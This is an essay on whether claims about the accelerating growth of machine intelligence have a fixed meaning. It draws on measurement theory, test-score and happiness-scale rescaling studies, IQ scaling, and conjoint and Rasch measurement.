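# Whether the growth rate of machine intelligence is a well-defined quantity

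## What a claim about growth requires of a scale

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans and transforms human history. Its defenders and many of its critics describe machine intelligence as doubling, speeding up or levelling off, as they would a population or an economy. These terms have a fixed meaning only for quantities with the right kind of scale. We need to establish whether intelligence has such a scale before asking whether the hypothesis is true, because no evidence can settle a claim whose truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

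The argument behind the hypothesis comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit: the process repeats, with each system building a successor that is better than it was at building the next one.

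In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides any such hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version that goes back to Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Thorstad objects mostly to the growth claim. The quantity has had less attention, although Eden (2010), in a list of questions for a conference, had already asked what, if anything, is accelerating.

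### Absolute and relative growth

"Growth rate" has two meanings. The absolute growth rate of a quantity y is its change per unit of time, written y'. The relative growth rate is the absolute rate divided by the quantity's current size, y'/y, usually quoted as a percentage. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, and a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms.

The debate keeps returning to four curves. Each row below follows one of them over five steps of time.

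| Curve | Level | Gain at each step | Percent gain at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 |
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | 2, 3, 5, 10, 30 | 20, 25, 33, 50, 100 |
| Logistic | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 96 | 15, 25, 25, 15, 6 | 150, 100, 50, 20, 7 |

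In hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate rises, so that the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. The row here is 60 divided by the number of steps left until step 6, so the formula divides by zero at step 6. Logistic growth has a ceiling, here 100. Its gain per step rises and then shrinks, while its percentage growth falls from the start.

On the exponential row, the absolute growth rate rises because each gain is twice the one before, but the relative growth rate is constant because each gain is 100 percent of the level before it. If y = A·exp(kt), the slope y' increases, since y'' = k²y is positive, while y'/y equals the constant k.

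This matters for the hypothesis because exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most advocates have wanted something faster. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

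Ord gets most of these curves out of one equation, A' = kA^r, where A is the capability of an AI system and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Subtracting a term kA²/K from the exponential case gives a logistic curve that levels off at K. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, but the equation is a bit misleading about this because it goes straight from the exponential to curves that do reach infinity. Ord's counterexample is A' = A log A. The relative growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit as A does. But each small increase dA takes time dA/(A log A), and the sum of those times as A goes to infinity is infinite. The result is a double exponential, which grows faster than every ordinary exponential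 but has a finite value on every date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. They hope that a hyperbola fits some long stretch of the curve before it fails. It is hard to predict where it will fail, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad contrasts it with a United Nations projection that population will plateau at around 11 billion by 2100. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about AI. It argues that reasoning methods kept the trend going after gains from scaling up base models levelled off, and that exponential progress will end if such breakthroughs stop.

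### What each type of scale permits

All of these curves describe numbers, and numbers describe machines only through some scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of scales after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years, without agreement, about whether human sensation can be measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers lose no information.

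Finishing order in a race is an ordinal scale. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 record who beat whom but not by how much, so any other numbers that keep the order, such as 1, 5 and 90, would work equally well.

Celsius is an interval scale, so its values can be stretched and shifted by replacing x with ax + b, where a is positive. Converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) is one such change. It keeps equal differences equal, so the step from 10 to 20 °C still matches the step from 20 to 30 °C. But it changes ratios, since 30 °C and 60 °C become 86 °F and 140 °F. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

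Mass is measured on a ratio scale, which means that its numbers can be changed only by multiplying them all by a positive constant, as when kilograms are converted to pounds. Mass has such a scale because objects can be physically combined. One can put two objects together on one pan of a balance and find a third that balances both. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the conditions under which such an operation, together with an ordering, determines the numbers except for the choice of unit. Zero then means no mass, and whether one object is twice as heavy as another does not depend on the unit.

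Stevens later added the log-interval scale, which permits replacing x by s·x^r, with s and r positive. Squaring, for example, turns 1, 2, 4 into 1, 4, 16, so equal ratios stay equal, but each doubling becomes a quadrupling. Exponentiating the numbers of an interval scale always produces a log-interval scale, because the arbitrary unit becomes an arbitrary exponent. In 1959 Stevens thought nobody had ever used the log-interval scale. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, reply that classical physics is full of such scales, and that physicists treat them as ratio scales by settling on particular exponents. Percentage changes on what looks like a ratio scale can therefore depend on a conventional choice of exponent.

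| Scale type | Permitted change | Example | Growth claims with a fixed meaning | Growth claims without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | finishing order | which is higher; the date on which one passed another | sizes of gains, acceleration, percent growth |
| Interval | ax + b | Celsius | the above, and: this year's gain against last year's; whether the curve bends upward; the value of y''/y' | percent growth, doubling times, "ten times as much" |
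| Log-interval | s·x^r | exponentials of an interval scale | order and dates, and: whether y'/y is rising, steady or falling, and by what factor it changed | the value of y'/y, doubling times, comparisons of gains |
| Ratio | ax | mass | all of the above, and: percent growth y'/y, doubling times, "ten times as much" | none of these |

The interval row follows from simple algebra. Replacing y with ay + b, where a is positive, changes the slope to ay' and the rate of change of the slope to ay''. The constant b drops out of both. The constant a cancels when one slope is divided by another, or y'' by y', and because it is positive, it cannot turn an upward bend into a downward one. But the relative growth rate becomes ay'/(ay + b), which still depends on b. For example, the exponential series 10, 20, 40 grows by 100 percent at each step. Moving the zero so that the series reads 110, 120, 140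 leaves the gains at 10 and 20, but growth now rises from 9 percent to 17 percent. An interval scale permits that shift, so the same history can show steady or accelerating relative growth depending on where the zero is placed.

The quantity y''/y' is the relative growth rate of the slope, and it is the closest equivalent to percent growth on a scale without a true zero. For an exponential with growth rate k, it equals k even if a constant is added to y. With only an interval scale of intelligence, one could therefore meaningfully say that the yearly gain doubles every three years, but not that intelligence itself does.

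Recent claims about AI require different types of scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects AI systems over 1,000 times as capable within six years, which requires a ratio scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models capability as an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in all domains. The index takes about 15 months to reach one half and about 3 more to reach 1. Comparing progress over those two periods requires an interval scale. If the index only ranks systems, the halfway mark could be placed anywhere between the ends, and the apparent acceleration could disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress raising the relative growth rate of technology, A'/A, at a sustained proportional pace. A ratio scale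 gives that rate a definite value, but a log-interval scale is enough for the definition, which depends on whether the rate keeps rising, not on how high it is.

Descriptions of the end state also differ in the kind of scale they need. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set their minimum at an intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, which is a ratio and so needs a ratio scale. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two gaps, so it needs only an interval scale.

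Statisticians have disputed Stevens's typology for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore old criticisms and newer ways of analysing data. Stevens had already conceded part of this when he wrote that averaging ordinal scores breaks the rules but often leads to fruitful results. Narens and Luce add that it is still unclear when invariance under the changes a scale permits is enough to make a statement meaningful. This section uses the typology for a more modest claim, which is compatible with all these criticisms. If a growth rate changes when someone moves an arbitrary zero, the rate partly depends on where the zero was placed.

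### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Is intelligence one thing?* A van's top speed and maximum load are each measured on a ratio scale, but its overall "performance" has no value until somebody decides how to weigh speed against load. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores AI models across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27 percent overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57 percent, with strong results in mathematics and weak ones in long-term memory. The total more than doubled, but the size of that increase depends partly on how the ten domains are weighted. Thorstad mentions doubts about whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, then grants that it is for the sake of argument.

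Even if intelligence is a single property, it may not have a scale that does more than rank. Mineral hardness is a single property, but the Mohs scale only ranks minerals from 1 to 10, and the distances between ranks have no meaning. Stevens similarly wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, without needing to define zero intelligence. Comparing people with one another does not require a zero, but calculating a percent growth rate does.

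Temperature measurement once posed a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that the fluids in thermometers expand at different rates, and that these rates are not proportional to one another. Two thermometers could therefore rank temperatures in the same order but disagree about which steps were equal. Mach held that no fact decided between them until scientists chose a standard fluid. Realists about measurement object that scientists would then have no reason to talk of error or try to reduce it. Equal steps of intelligence may likewise exist to be discovered, or someone may have to stipulate them. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) requires that qualitative statements about growth still hold after any change of the form ax + b, which is the interval-scale condition, and then fixes one canonical scale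 built from models' errors on a set of tasks. Such a convention lets everyone compute the same percentage, but the chosen zero need not mark an absence of intelligence.

A claim about growth in machine intelligence requires a metric that measures intelligence. Psychologists call this property construct validity, and a metric can lack it even if its scale is sound. O'Neill and colleagues get their factor of 1,000 from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has doubled about every seven months. Task length is a duration, and durations have a true zero, so "1,000 times as long" is meaningful. "1,000 times as capable" follows only if capability is proportional to task length, and they give no argument that it is. They do warn that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Thorstad discusses a similar claim, that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million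 in fifty years. Anything that doubles every two years grows by about that factor in fifty years, and Thorstad reasonably asks which notion of intelligence could make the claim true and still let it support the singularity hypothesis.

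## Why "accelerating" is not preserved when a scale is relabelled

The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that keeps their order, which is called a monotone rescaling. This preserves which of two machines is better, but it can turn accelerating progress into steady or slowing progress. The claim that progress is accelerating is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses which numbers to assign.

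Let y(t) be the score of the best machine at time t, and suppose that it rises smoothly without ever pausing. Let f be the function that converts old scores into new ones, with a positive slope f' so that it preserves order. By the chain rule, the speed of progress on the new scale is f'(y)·y'. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

f''(y)·(y')² + f'(y)·y''

The right-hand term has the same sign as y'', so it keeps the direction of the old curve's bend. The left-hand term depends on how the new scale spaces its numbers, and is positive where f spreads higher scores apart and negative where it squeezes them together. Preserving order doesn't restrict f'', so there is always an f that makes the sum positive, negative or zero. On an interval scale f'' is always zero, so the new curve bends the same way as the old one.

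A second argument proves the stronger result that relabelling can make progress follow any rising curve. Each level of capability can be labelled with the date on which the best machine reached it. Because y always rises, every level gets one date and higher levels get later dates, so the dates are an acceptable ordinal scale. On this scale progress is exactly linear, at one year per year. Any other rising curve g(t) can be produced by labelling each level with the value of g at its date. If g is e^t, progress is exponential. If g is 1/(T − t), progress becomes infinite at T, which can be any future date, provided that machines keep improving until then. In symbols, the rescaling f(y) = g(y⁻¹(y)), where y⁻¹ gives the date for a level, turns the history y(t) into g(t).

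### One history on four scales

Suppose the best machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. The table shows these scores on the original scale and on three other scales that keep them in the same order.

| Scale | Scores in years 0 to 4 | Yearly gains | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | exponential |
| log₂ y | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | linear |
| √(log₂ y) | 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 | 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | decelerating |
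| 1/(5 − log₂ y) | 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.17, 0.50 | hyperbolic, infinite at year 5 |

On the logarithmic scale, the two terms of the formula cancel. The bend in the old curve contributes ln 2, about 0.69, and the compression of high scores contributes −ln 2. Taking the square root of the logarithmic score compresses high scores further, so the gains shrink.

The apparent explosion in the last row comes from the choice of scale. The relative growth rate climbs from 25 percent to 100 percent, and in year 5 the formula divides by zero. On the original scale, the machine scores 32 that year, which is one more doubling like the four before it. The fourth scale cannot rank anything at or above that score. A model in which intelligence goes to infinity at a finite date therefore needs at least an interval scale for that date to mean anything, because a monotone rescaling can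 turn a finite score into an infinite one, while replacing x with ax + b cannot.

### What relabelling cannot change

All four scales agree about a good deal:

- **Order.** If one machine scores higher than another on y, it scores higher on f(y).
- **The date at which a machine passes a level.** The moment when y(t) = a is also the moment when f(y(t)) = f(a).
- **Who leads, and by how many months.** If a rival reaches the leader's old level nine months later, it is nine months behind at that level on every scale. How many points behind it is depends on the scale.
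- **How long two developers took over the same stretch.** If one developer took twelve months to get from level a to level b and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that stretch, whatever the numbers.

The last comparison also works at a single level. When two developers pass level a, their speeds on the new scale are f'(a) times their speeds on the old one. The factor f'(a) is the same for both, so it cancels when one speed is divided by the other. (This doesn't show that the faster developer is better at research, since whoever comes second may have copied the first.)

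Comparing the time from a to b with the time from b to c does not settle whether progress sped up, because that also depends on the relative sizes of the two stretches, which vary with the scale. In the example, the best machine takes two years to get from 1 to 4 and two more to get from 4 to 16. These durations are the same on every scale. But the second stretch is four times as large as the first on the original scale (12 points against 3), equal to it on the logarithmic scale, and less than half as large on the scale that takes the square root of the logarithm. Even if the second stretch had taken only one year, progress on the square-root scale would have slowed from an average of 0.71 units a year to 0.59.

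Researchers have the same problem when they compare trends across different school tests. *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) develops statistics that stay the same under every monotone rescaling. Medians keep their order under such a rescaling, though their values change, because the middle pupil in each group stays in the middle. Most research on group differences uses averages, and rescaling can change which group has the higher average.

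### Test scores and the growth of a gap

Economists have studied this problem in detail using test scores. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that the gap in average reading scores between black and white American children was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply in the early school years. Saying that a gap widened is the same kind of claim as saying that growth accelerated, since both compare one difference in scores with another. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked how much of the widening came from the way the tests spaced their scores.

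They begin with a toy test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order, so that a pupil is at level a, b, c or d. Two black pupils are at a and c, and two white pupils are at b and c. A year later, every pupil has moved up one level. If the levels are equally spaced, the gap between the black and white averages stays the same. If b and c are almost the same level of achievement, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If a is close to b, and c is close to d, the gap rises from zero to 1.15.

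For the real data, they searched through order-preserving functions for the ones that made the gap grow least and most between kindergarten and third grade. They used two tests. The Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) has few enough possible scores that they could choose the spacing between each pair of neighbouring scores. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), which followed children who entered kindergarten in 1998, has a nearly continuous score, so they used increasing sixth-degree polynomials. The table gives the gap in standard deviations at the start and end of the period.

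| Scale | PIAT | ECLS-K |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Chosen to minimise growth | 0.24 to 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Chosen to maximise growth | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.75 |
| Chosen to correlate best with another test | 0.24 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

The extreme scales look odd on the PIAT because they are nearly flat, with a few large jumps. Bond and Lang partly defend them, because early reading may develop in steps. The most common PIAT score in kindergarten and first grade was 18, the highest a child could get without reaching the comprehension section. But they concede that bounds this wide aren't very useful.

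The bottom row is their attempt to do better. It uses the scale on which a child's score best matches the same child's result on another test: a vocabulary test before age four for the PIAT, and the third-grade test for the ECLS-K. On the ECLS-K, the gap still grows, but only after first grade. On the PIAT, it shrinks slightly. The PIAT result is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes that the data will pick the scale, because the change of scale raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.35 and yet reversed the trend. (About 18 percent of the third-graders also scored above every kindergartner, in a range where the method had nothing to fit.)

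### When a ranking of averages is safe

One group has a higher average than another on every increasing scale exactly when the share of its members who score above each possible cutoff is at least as large as the other group's, and larger for at least one cutoff. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each group has the larger share above some cutoff, which group has the higher average depends on the scale.

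The condition is much harder to meet for a change in a gap. *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* (Nielsen, 2015) gives the condition for a narrowing gap: the higher group's earlier scores must dominate its later ones, and the lower group's later scores must dominate its earlier ones. This means the higher group has to get worse while the lower group gets better. If both groups improve, as children do as they go through school, the condition can't settle whether the gap has narrowed.

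Nielsen measured how far a scale must depart from the published one to reverse a result. The two scales had to disagree by at least 2 standard deviations somewhere to reverse the black-white reading gap in one survey of young Americans. A disagreement of 0.15 standard deviations was enough to reverse the *change* in the reading gap between richer and poorer pupils in two other surveys. Growth claims about AI resemble the second result, which is easier to reverse, because they compare gains with one another.

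Methods that use only the order of scores can sometimes show whether a gap has changed. *The Income-Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality* (Nielsen, 2015) reports that the usual methods, which treat scores as an interval scale, showed no change in the achievement gap between richer and poorer American youths between surveys begun in 1979 and 1997. In the 2025 version, Nielsen uses only the order of scores and finds that the reading gap unambiguously fell, while the change in mathematics depends on the scale.

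### Happiness scales, and the reply

Happiness surveys ask people to choose an answer such as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, tested nine well-known findings from such surveys and could not establish any of them from the order of the answers alone. With three possible answers, ranking two groups by order alone requires, among other things, that nobody in the happier group picks the lowest answer and nobody in the other group picks the highest, and no pair of groups met this condition.

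Researchers usually rank groups by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each one. Bond and Lang show that this assumption settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Replacing happiness h with e^(ch), where c is positive, keeps everyone in order but stretches the top of the scale. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which increases with the spread. For example, if one group has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.2, the first is happier on the original scale. The averages become equal when c is 2(1 − 0.8)/(1.2² − 1²), about 0.91, and above that the second group is happier. If the group with the larger spread also has the higher mean, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead.

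One of the nine findings is that Americans did not become happier on average as the country became richer. Under the bell-curve assumption, higher national income went with slightly lower average happiness and a smaller spread. Stretching the bottom of the scale with c = 0.68 removes the negative relation, and a stronger stretch makes it positive. The positive relation becomes statistically significant at the 5 percent level only when c reaches 2.25. Bond and Lang compare skewed scales with money to show that such scales need not be absurd. For a standard deviation of 1, c = 1.29 gives a distribution about as skewed as American incomes.

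Other researchers replied that people don't use answer scales in such extreme ways. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argue that respondents space their answers roughly evenly, and that for many demographic variables a reversal is impossible or implausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measure how far a rescaling departs from even spacing. Their "cost" of a rescaling is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value that this could have. It is 0 if the gaps are all equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

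Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the points of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, at the distances they had in mind when they answered. The points started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. After checks and corrections, the average departure from equal spacing was 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60 percent could change sign under some monotone rescaling, but only about 25 percent could if the departure from equal spacing stayed within the range typical of respondents. Hardly any of the statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions rested on could change sign within that range. The relative sizes of estimates were less secure. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment still varied a lot under mild rescalings.

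This is a good answer to the claim that happiness research can't establish the sign of anything, but it helps much less with acceleration. Suppose a machine scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, and we respace the scores so that each yearly gain is 30 percent larger than the last. The unevenness of the new spacing is also about 0.17. Reversing the order of the gaps leaves the unevenness unchanged and makes each gain 23 percent smaller than the last. So an amount of unevenness that is ordinary among survey respondents can turn five years of steady progress into marked acceleration or slowdown.

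### Does a limit to "reasonable" scales rescue growth claims?

Some comparisons of distance survive relabelling if the permitted scales are restricted. Nielsen argues against giving up on distances altogether, using the example of three students who score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, an American college admission test. The second student is plausibly closer to the third than to the first, even if nobody knows the true spacing. Suppose a point is never worth more than m times as much in one part of the scale as in another. Then a gain that is more than m times as large as another, in points, remains larger on every permitted scale. The SAT gaps are 500 and 10, so Nielsen's comparison holds if m is below 50.

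In the doubling example, the gain in the fourth year is eight times the gain in the first, so if m is 4, more progress certainly happened in the fourth year than in the first. But each year's gain is only twice the one before, so the same limit doesn't determine whether progress sped up from any one year to the next. The logarithm exceeds this limit because, between 1 and 16, it makes a point at the bottom worth sixteen times a point at the top.

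Another possible restriction allows the logarithm but no relabelling that compresses high scores more. A history then accelerates on every permitted scale if its logarithm accelerates. Hyperbolic growth meets this condition, but exponential growth doesn't, because its logarithm is a straight line. This is probably the best argument for taking claims of faster-than-exponential growth more seriously than claims of exponential growth. However, it requires a scale with a true zero, since moving the zero can change whether the logarithm accelerates.

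Any limit to "reasonable" relabellings still has to be justified. In happiness research, respondents choose the numbers, so researchers can ask them what spacing they meant. Nobody had a spacing in mind when an AI model scored 60 percent on a benchmark. Simplicity is not much of a guide either, because a quantity and its logarithm are both simple. Engineers routinely describe sound by its power in watts and by its level in decibels, which is a logarithmic scale. If both kinds of scale count as reasonable, it remains open whether progress is linear or exponential, which is what a good part of the argument about AI is about.

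A better justification would tie the scores to something outside the test. In a follow-up, Bond and Lang rescale school tests by how much education the pupils eventually complete. Nielsen ties scores to adult outcomes and estimates that the gap between richer and poorer youths narrowed by the equivalent of $30,000 to $50,000 in lifetime income. Money has a ratio scale, but the result still depends on the choice of outcome and its form. Bond and Lang note that tying scores to wages gives a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages, and they call the choice "essentially a welfare judgment". The same would hold if someone tied AI scores to the revenue that models generate. The growth rate would then have a definite value, but it would be the growth rate of revenue, and connecting it to intelligence would take a further argument.

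## IQ scores and whether mental ability is a quantity

IQ is the best-known number for mental ability, and people sometimes imagine a future machine with an IQ of 1,000. The score began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old scored 120. This doesn't work for adults, whose average test performance stops rising with age, and modern tests use a person's rank instead.

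A test publisher gives the test to a large, representative sample of people of a certain age and ranks them by raw score, the number of questions they answered correctly. For each raw score, the publisher finds the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the same share of people below it. The IQ is 100 plus 15 for every standard deviation that this point lies above the mean. The table shows this conversion for an invented test with 60 questions.

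| Raw score | Share of the sample below | Standard deviations from the mean | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 47 | 84% | 1 | 115 |
| 51 | 97.7% | 2 | 130 |
| 53 | 99.9% | 3 | 145 |

Raw-score gaps of 9, 7, 4 and 2 all become gaps of 15 IQ points. Any rescaling of the raw scores that preserves their order would leave everyone's IQ unchanged, because the procedure uses only that order and takes the distances from the bell curve. Lewis (2026) therefore says in *General capability* that IQ intervals are equal by stipulation. If a publisher reported percentiles instead, everyone would stay in the same order, but the step from IQ 100 to 115 would be about sixteen times as large as the step from 130 to 145.

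"50 percent more intelligent" has even less meaning, because IQ has no true zero. Someone with an IQ of 150 scores 50 percent higher than someone with the average IQ of 100. On another scale psychologists use, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the same two people score 83 and 50, so the first scores 67 percent higher.

An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, and the highest-ranked would have an IQ of about 200. If a machine outperformed everyone, scores of 300 and 1,000 would both mean only that it ranks above every human. Ranking machines against each other doesn't help much, because a company could raise the IQ of every good model by running a million copies of a bad one. Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence* (2014), that nobody would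 know what an imagined AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do.

### Michell's objection

A better test might fix some of this, but only if differences in mental ability have sizes that a test could measure. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that nobody has shown that they do. An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Length is a quantity, so there is a definite length that, added to 2 metres, makes 5 metres. The mathematician Otto Hölder set out the axioms for quantities in 1901, and Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complains that psychologists leave them out of their training. By "pathological science" he means that psychologists assume abilities are quantities, do not test the assumption and hardly notice that they are making it. He blames psychologists' wish to look scientific and their need for research money.

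Michell objects partly to Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to rules, because it counts any scoring procedure as measurement. Psychologists then argued that test scores form an interval scale because researchers routinely shift and rescale them. Michell replies that this reasoning is backwards, since the structure of the attribute should determine which changes to the numbers are harmless.

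As evidence that mental ability is a quantity, Michell wants a theory of what makes one question demand exactly two or three times as much ability as another. Psychologists such as Jean Piaget have explained why some problems are harder than others, but their theories give only the order of difficulty.

Michell later went further, arguing that mental attributes are only ordinal. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, illustrates the argument with depression. Suppose A is more depressed than B because A is more prone to suicidal thoughts, and B is more depressed than C because B is more vulnerable to anxiety. The two differences are of different kinds, so neither is larger. If intelligence is like this, its growth rate has no numerical value for a better test to find.

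Larroulet Philippi concludes that this doesn't defeat the optimists, who need not describe the attribute in Michell's way. They can also point to temperature, which people first knew only as hotter and colder and which took physicists centuries to quantify. But physicists justified their scale by connecting temperature with other quantities and making predictions that were roughly correct, so optimists who rely on this comparison need similar evidence for mental ability.

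### Getting distances out of an order

Nobody can combine two people's abilities the way one can combine two objects on a balance, but in 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that an interval scale doesn't require this. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, is the best reply to the claim that psychology can only produce ranks. It needs two factors that together produce an ordered result. For a test, the factors could be the pupils' ability and the questions' easiness, and the result is the chance of a correct answer. One then checks whether every pupil and every question can be given a number so that the sums put all the pupil-question pairs in order of that chance.

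This is possible only if the results meet a condition called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be groups of pupils, and x, y and z be questions. Suppose that b does at least as well on x as a does on y, and that c does at least as well on y as b does on z. Then c must do at least as well on x as a does on z. If sums explain the order, the two assumptions are

b + x ≥ a + y and c + y ≥ b + z.

Adding them and cancelling b and y, which appear on both sides, leaves c + x ≥ a + z.

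Here are some invented success rates, in percent.

| | Hard question (x) | Medium question (y) | Easy question (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pupils (a) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Average pupils (b) | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Strong pupils (c) | 50 | 75 | 90 |

Both assumptions hold, since 25 is more than 20 and 75 is more than 70. The conclusion holds too, since 50 is more than 40. Adding each of the abilities 0, 1.2 and 2.5 to each of the easiness values 0, 1 and 2 gives nine sums in the same order as the nine percentages.

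If the 50 were 35, stronger pupils would still do better on every question, and every group would still do better on easier questions, so the table would still rank both pupils and questions perfectly. But 35 is less than 40, and no numbers for ability and easiness can have sums in this order. Double cancellation can therefore fail even when the ranking is perfect, so it tests something beyond order. Michell says to look for that extra structure in comparisons between an abler person on a harder question and a less able person on an easier one, where order alone doesn't determine who does better.

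The distances come from trade-offs between ability and difficulty. Suppose average pupils do exactly as well on the hard question as weak pupils do on the medium one. Suppose also that strong pupils do as well on the hard question as average pupils do on the medium one. The change from the medium question to the hard one then offsets both the step from weak to average and the step from average to strong, so those steps are equal. With enough pupils and questions, one can count off equal steps along the whole range. Every other pair of questions must give the same result, and double cancellation and a series of more complicated conditions test whether they do.

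Conjoint measurement partly escapes the relabelling argument, because stretching the top of the ability scale would stop the sums from matching the results. But the results don't show that ability and easiness should be added rather than multiplied. Exponentiating all the numbers turns the sums into products, which put the pairs in the same order. A pupil who gains one unit a year on the additive scale then grows by 172 percent a year on the multiplicative one, so conjoint measurement would rule out most relabellings, but not the one that turns linear growth into exponential growth.

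*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) gives an example of how the choice of scale could matter. A firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist finds that the records meet the conditions for giving each worker a productivity score, and calculates the scores. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output depends only on the share of time the machine runs and the share of time the worker works, and proposes the worker's share as the measure of productivity. The theorist's score is the logarithm of the engineer's. Both have measured something real, and the firm has to decide which it cares about.

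### The Rasch model and its paradox

Real test results are too noisy for a direct check of these conditions, because each pupil usually answers each question once. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that builds chance in. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)).

In the Rasch model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher. The model is the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), which infers ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. Its dependence on a difference gives it the additive structure that Luce and Tukey described.

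In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer called the Rasch model a practical way to do conjoint measurement. They tried it on nine yes-or-no items about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a history of drug use, and treated the total as a measure of the ability to complete parole. A program that searched through monotone rescalings for the most nearly additive one gave scores that correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch scores. Despite this close agreement, six of the nine items failed a test of the model's requirement that an item be equally difficult for people of all levels of ability.

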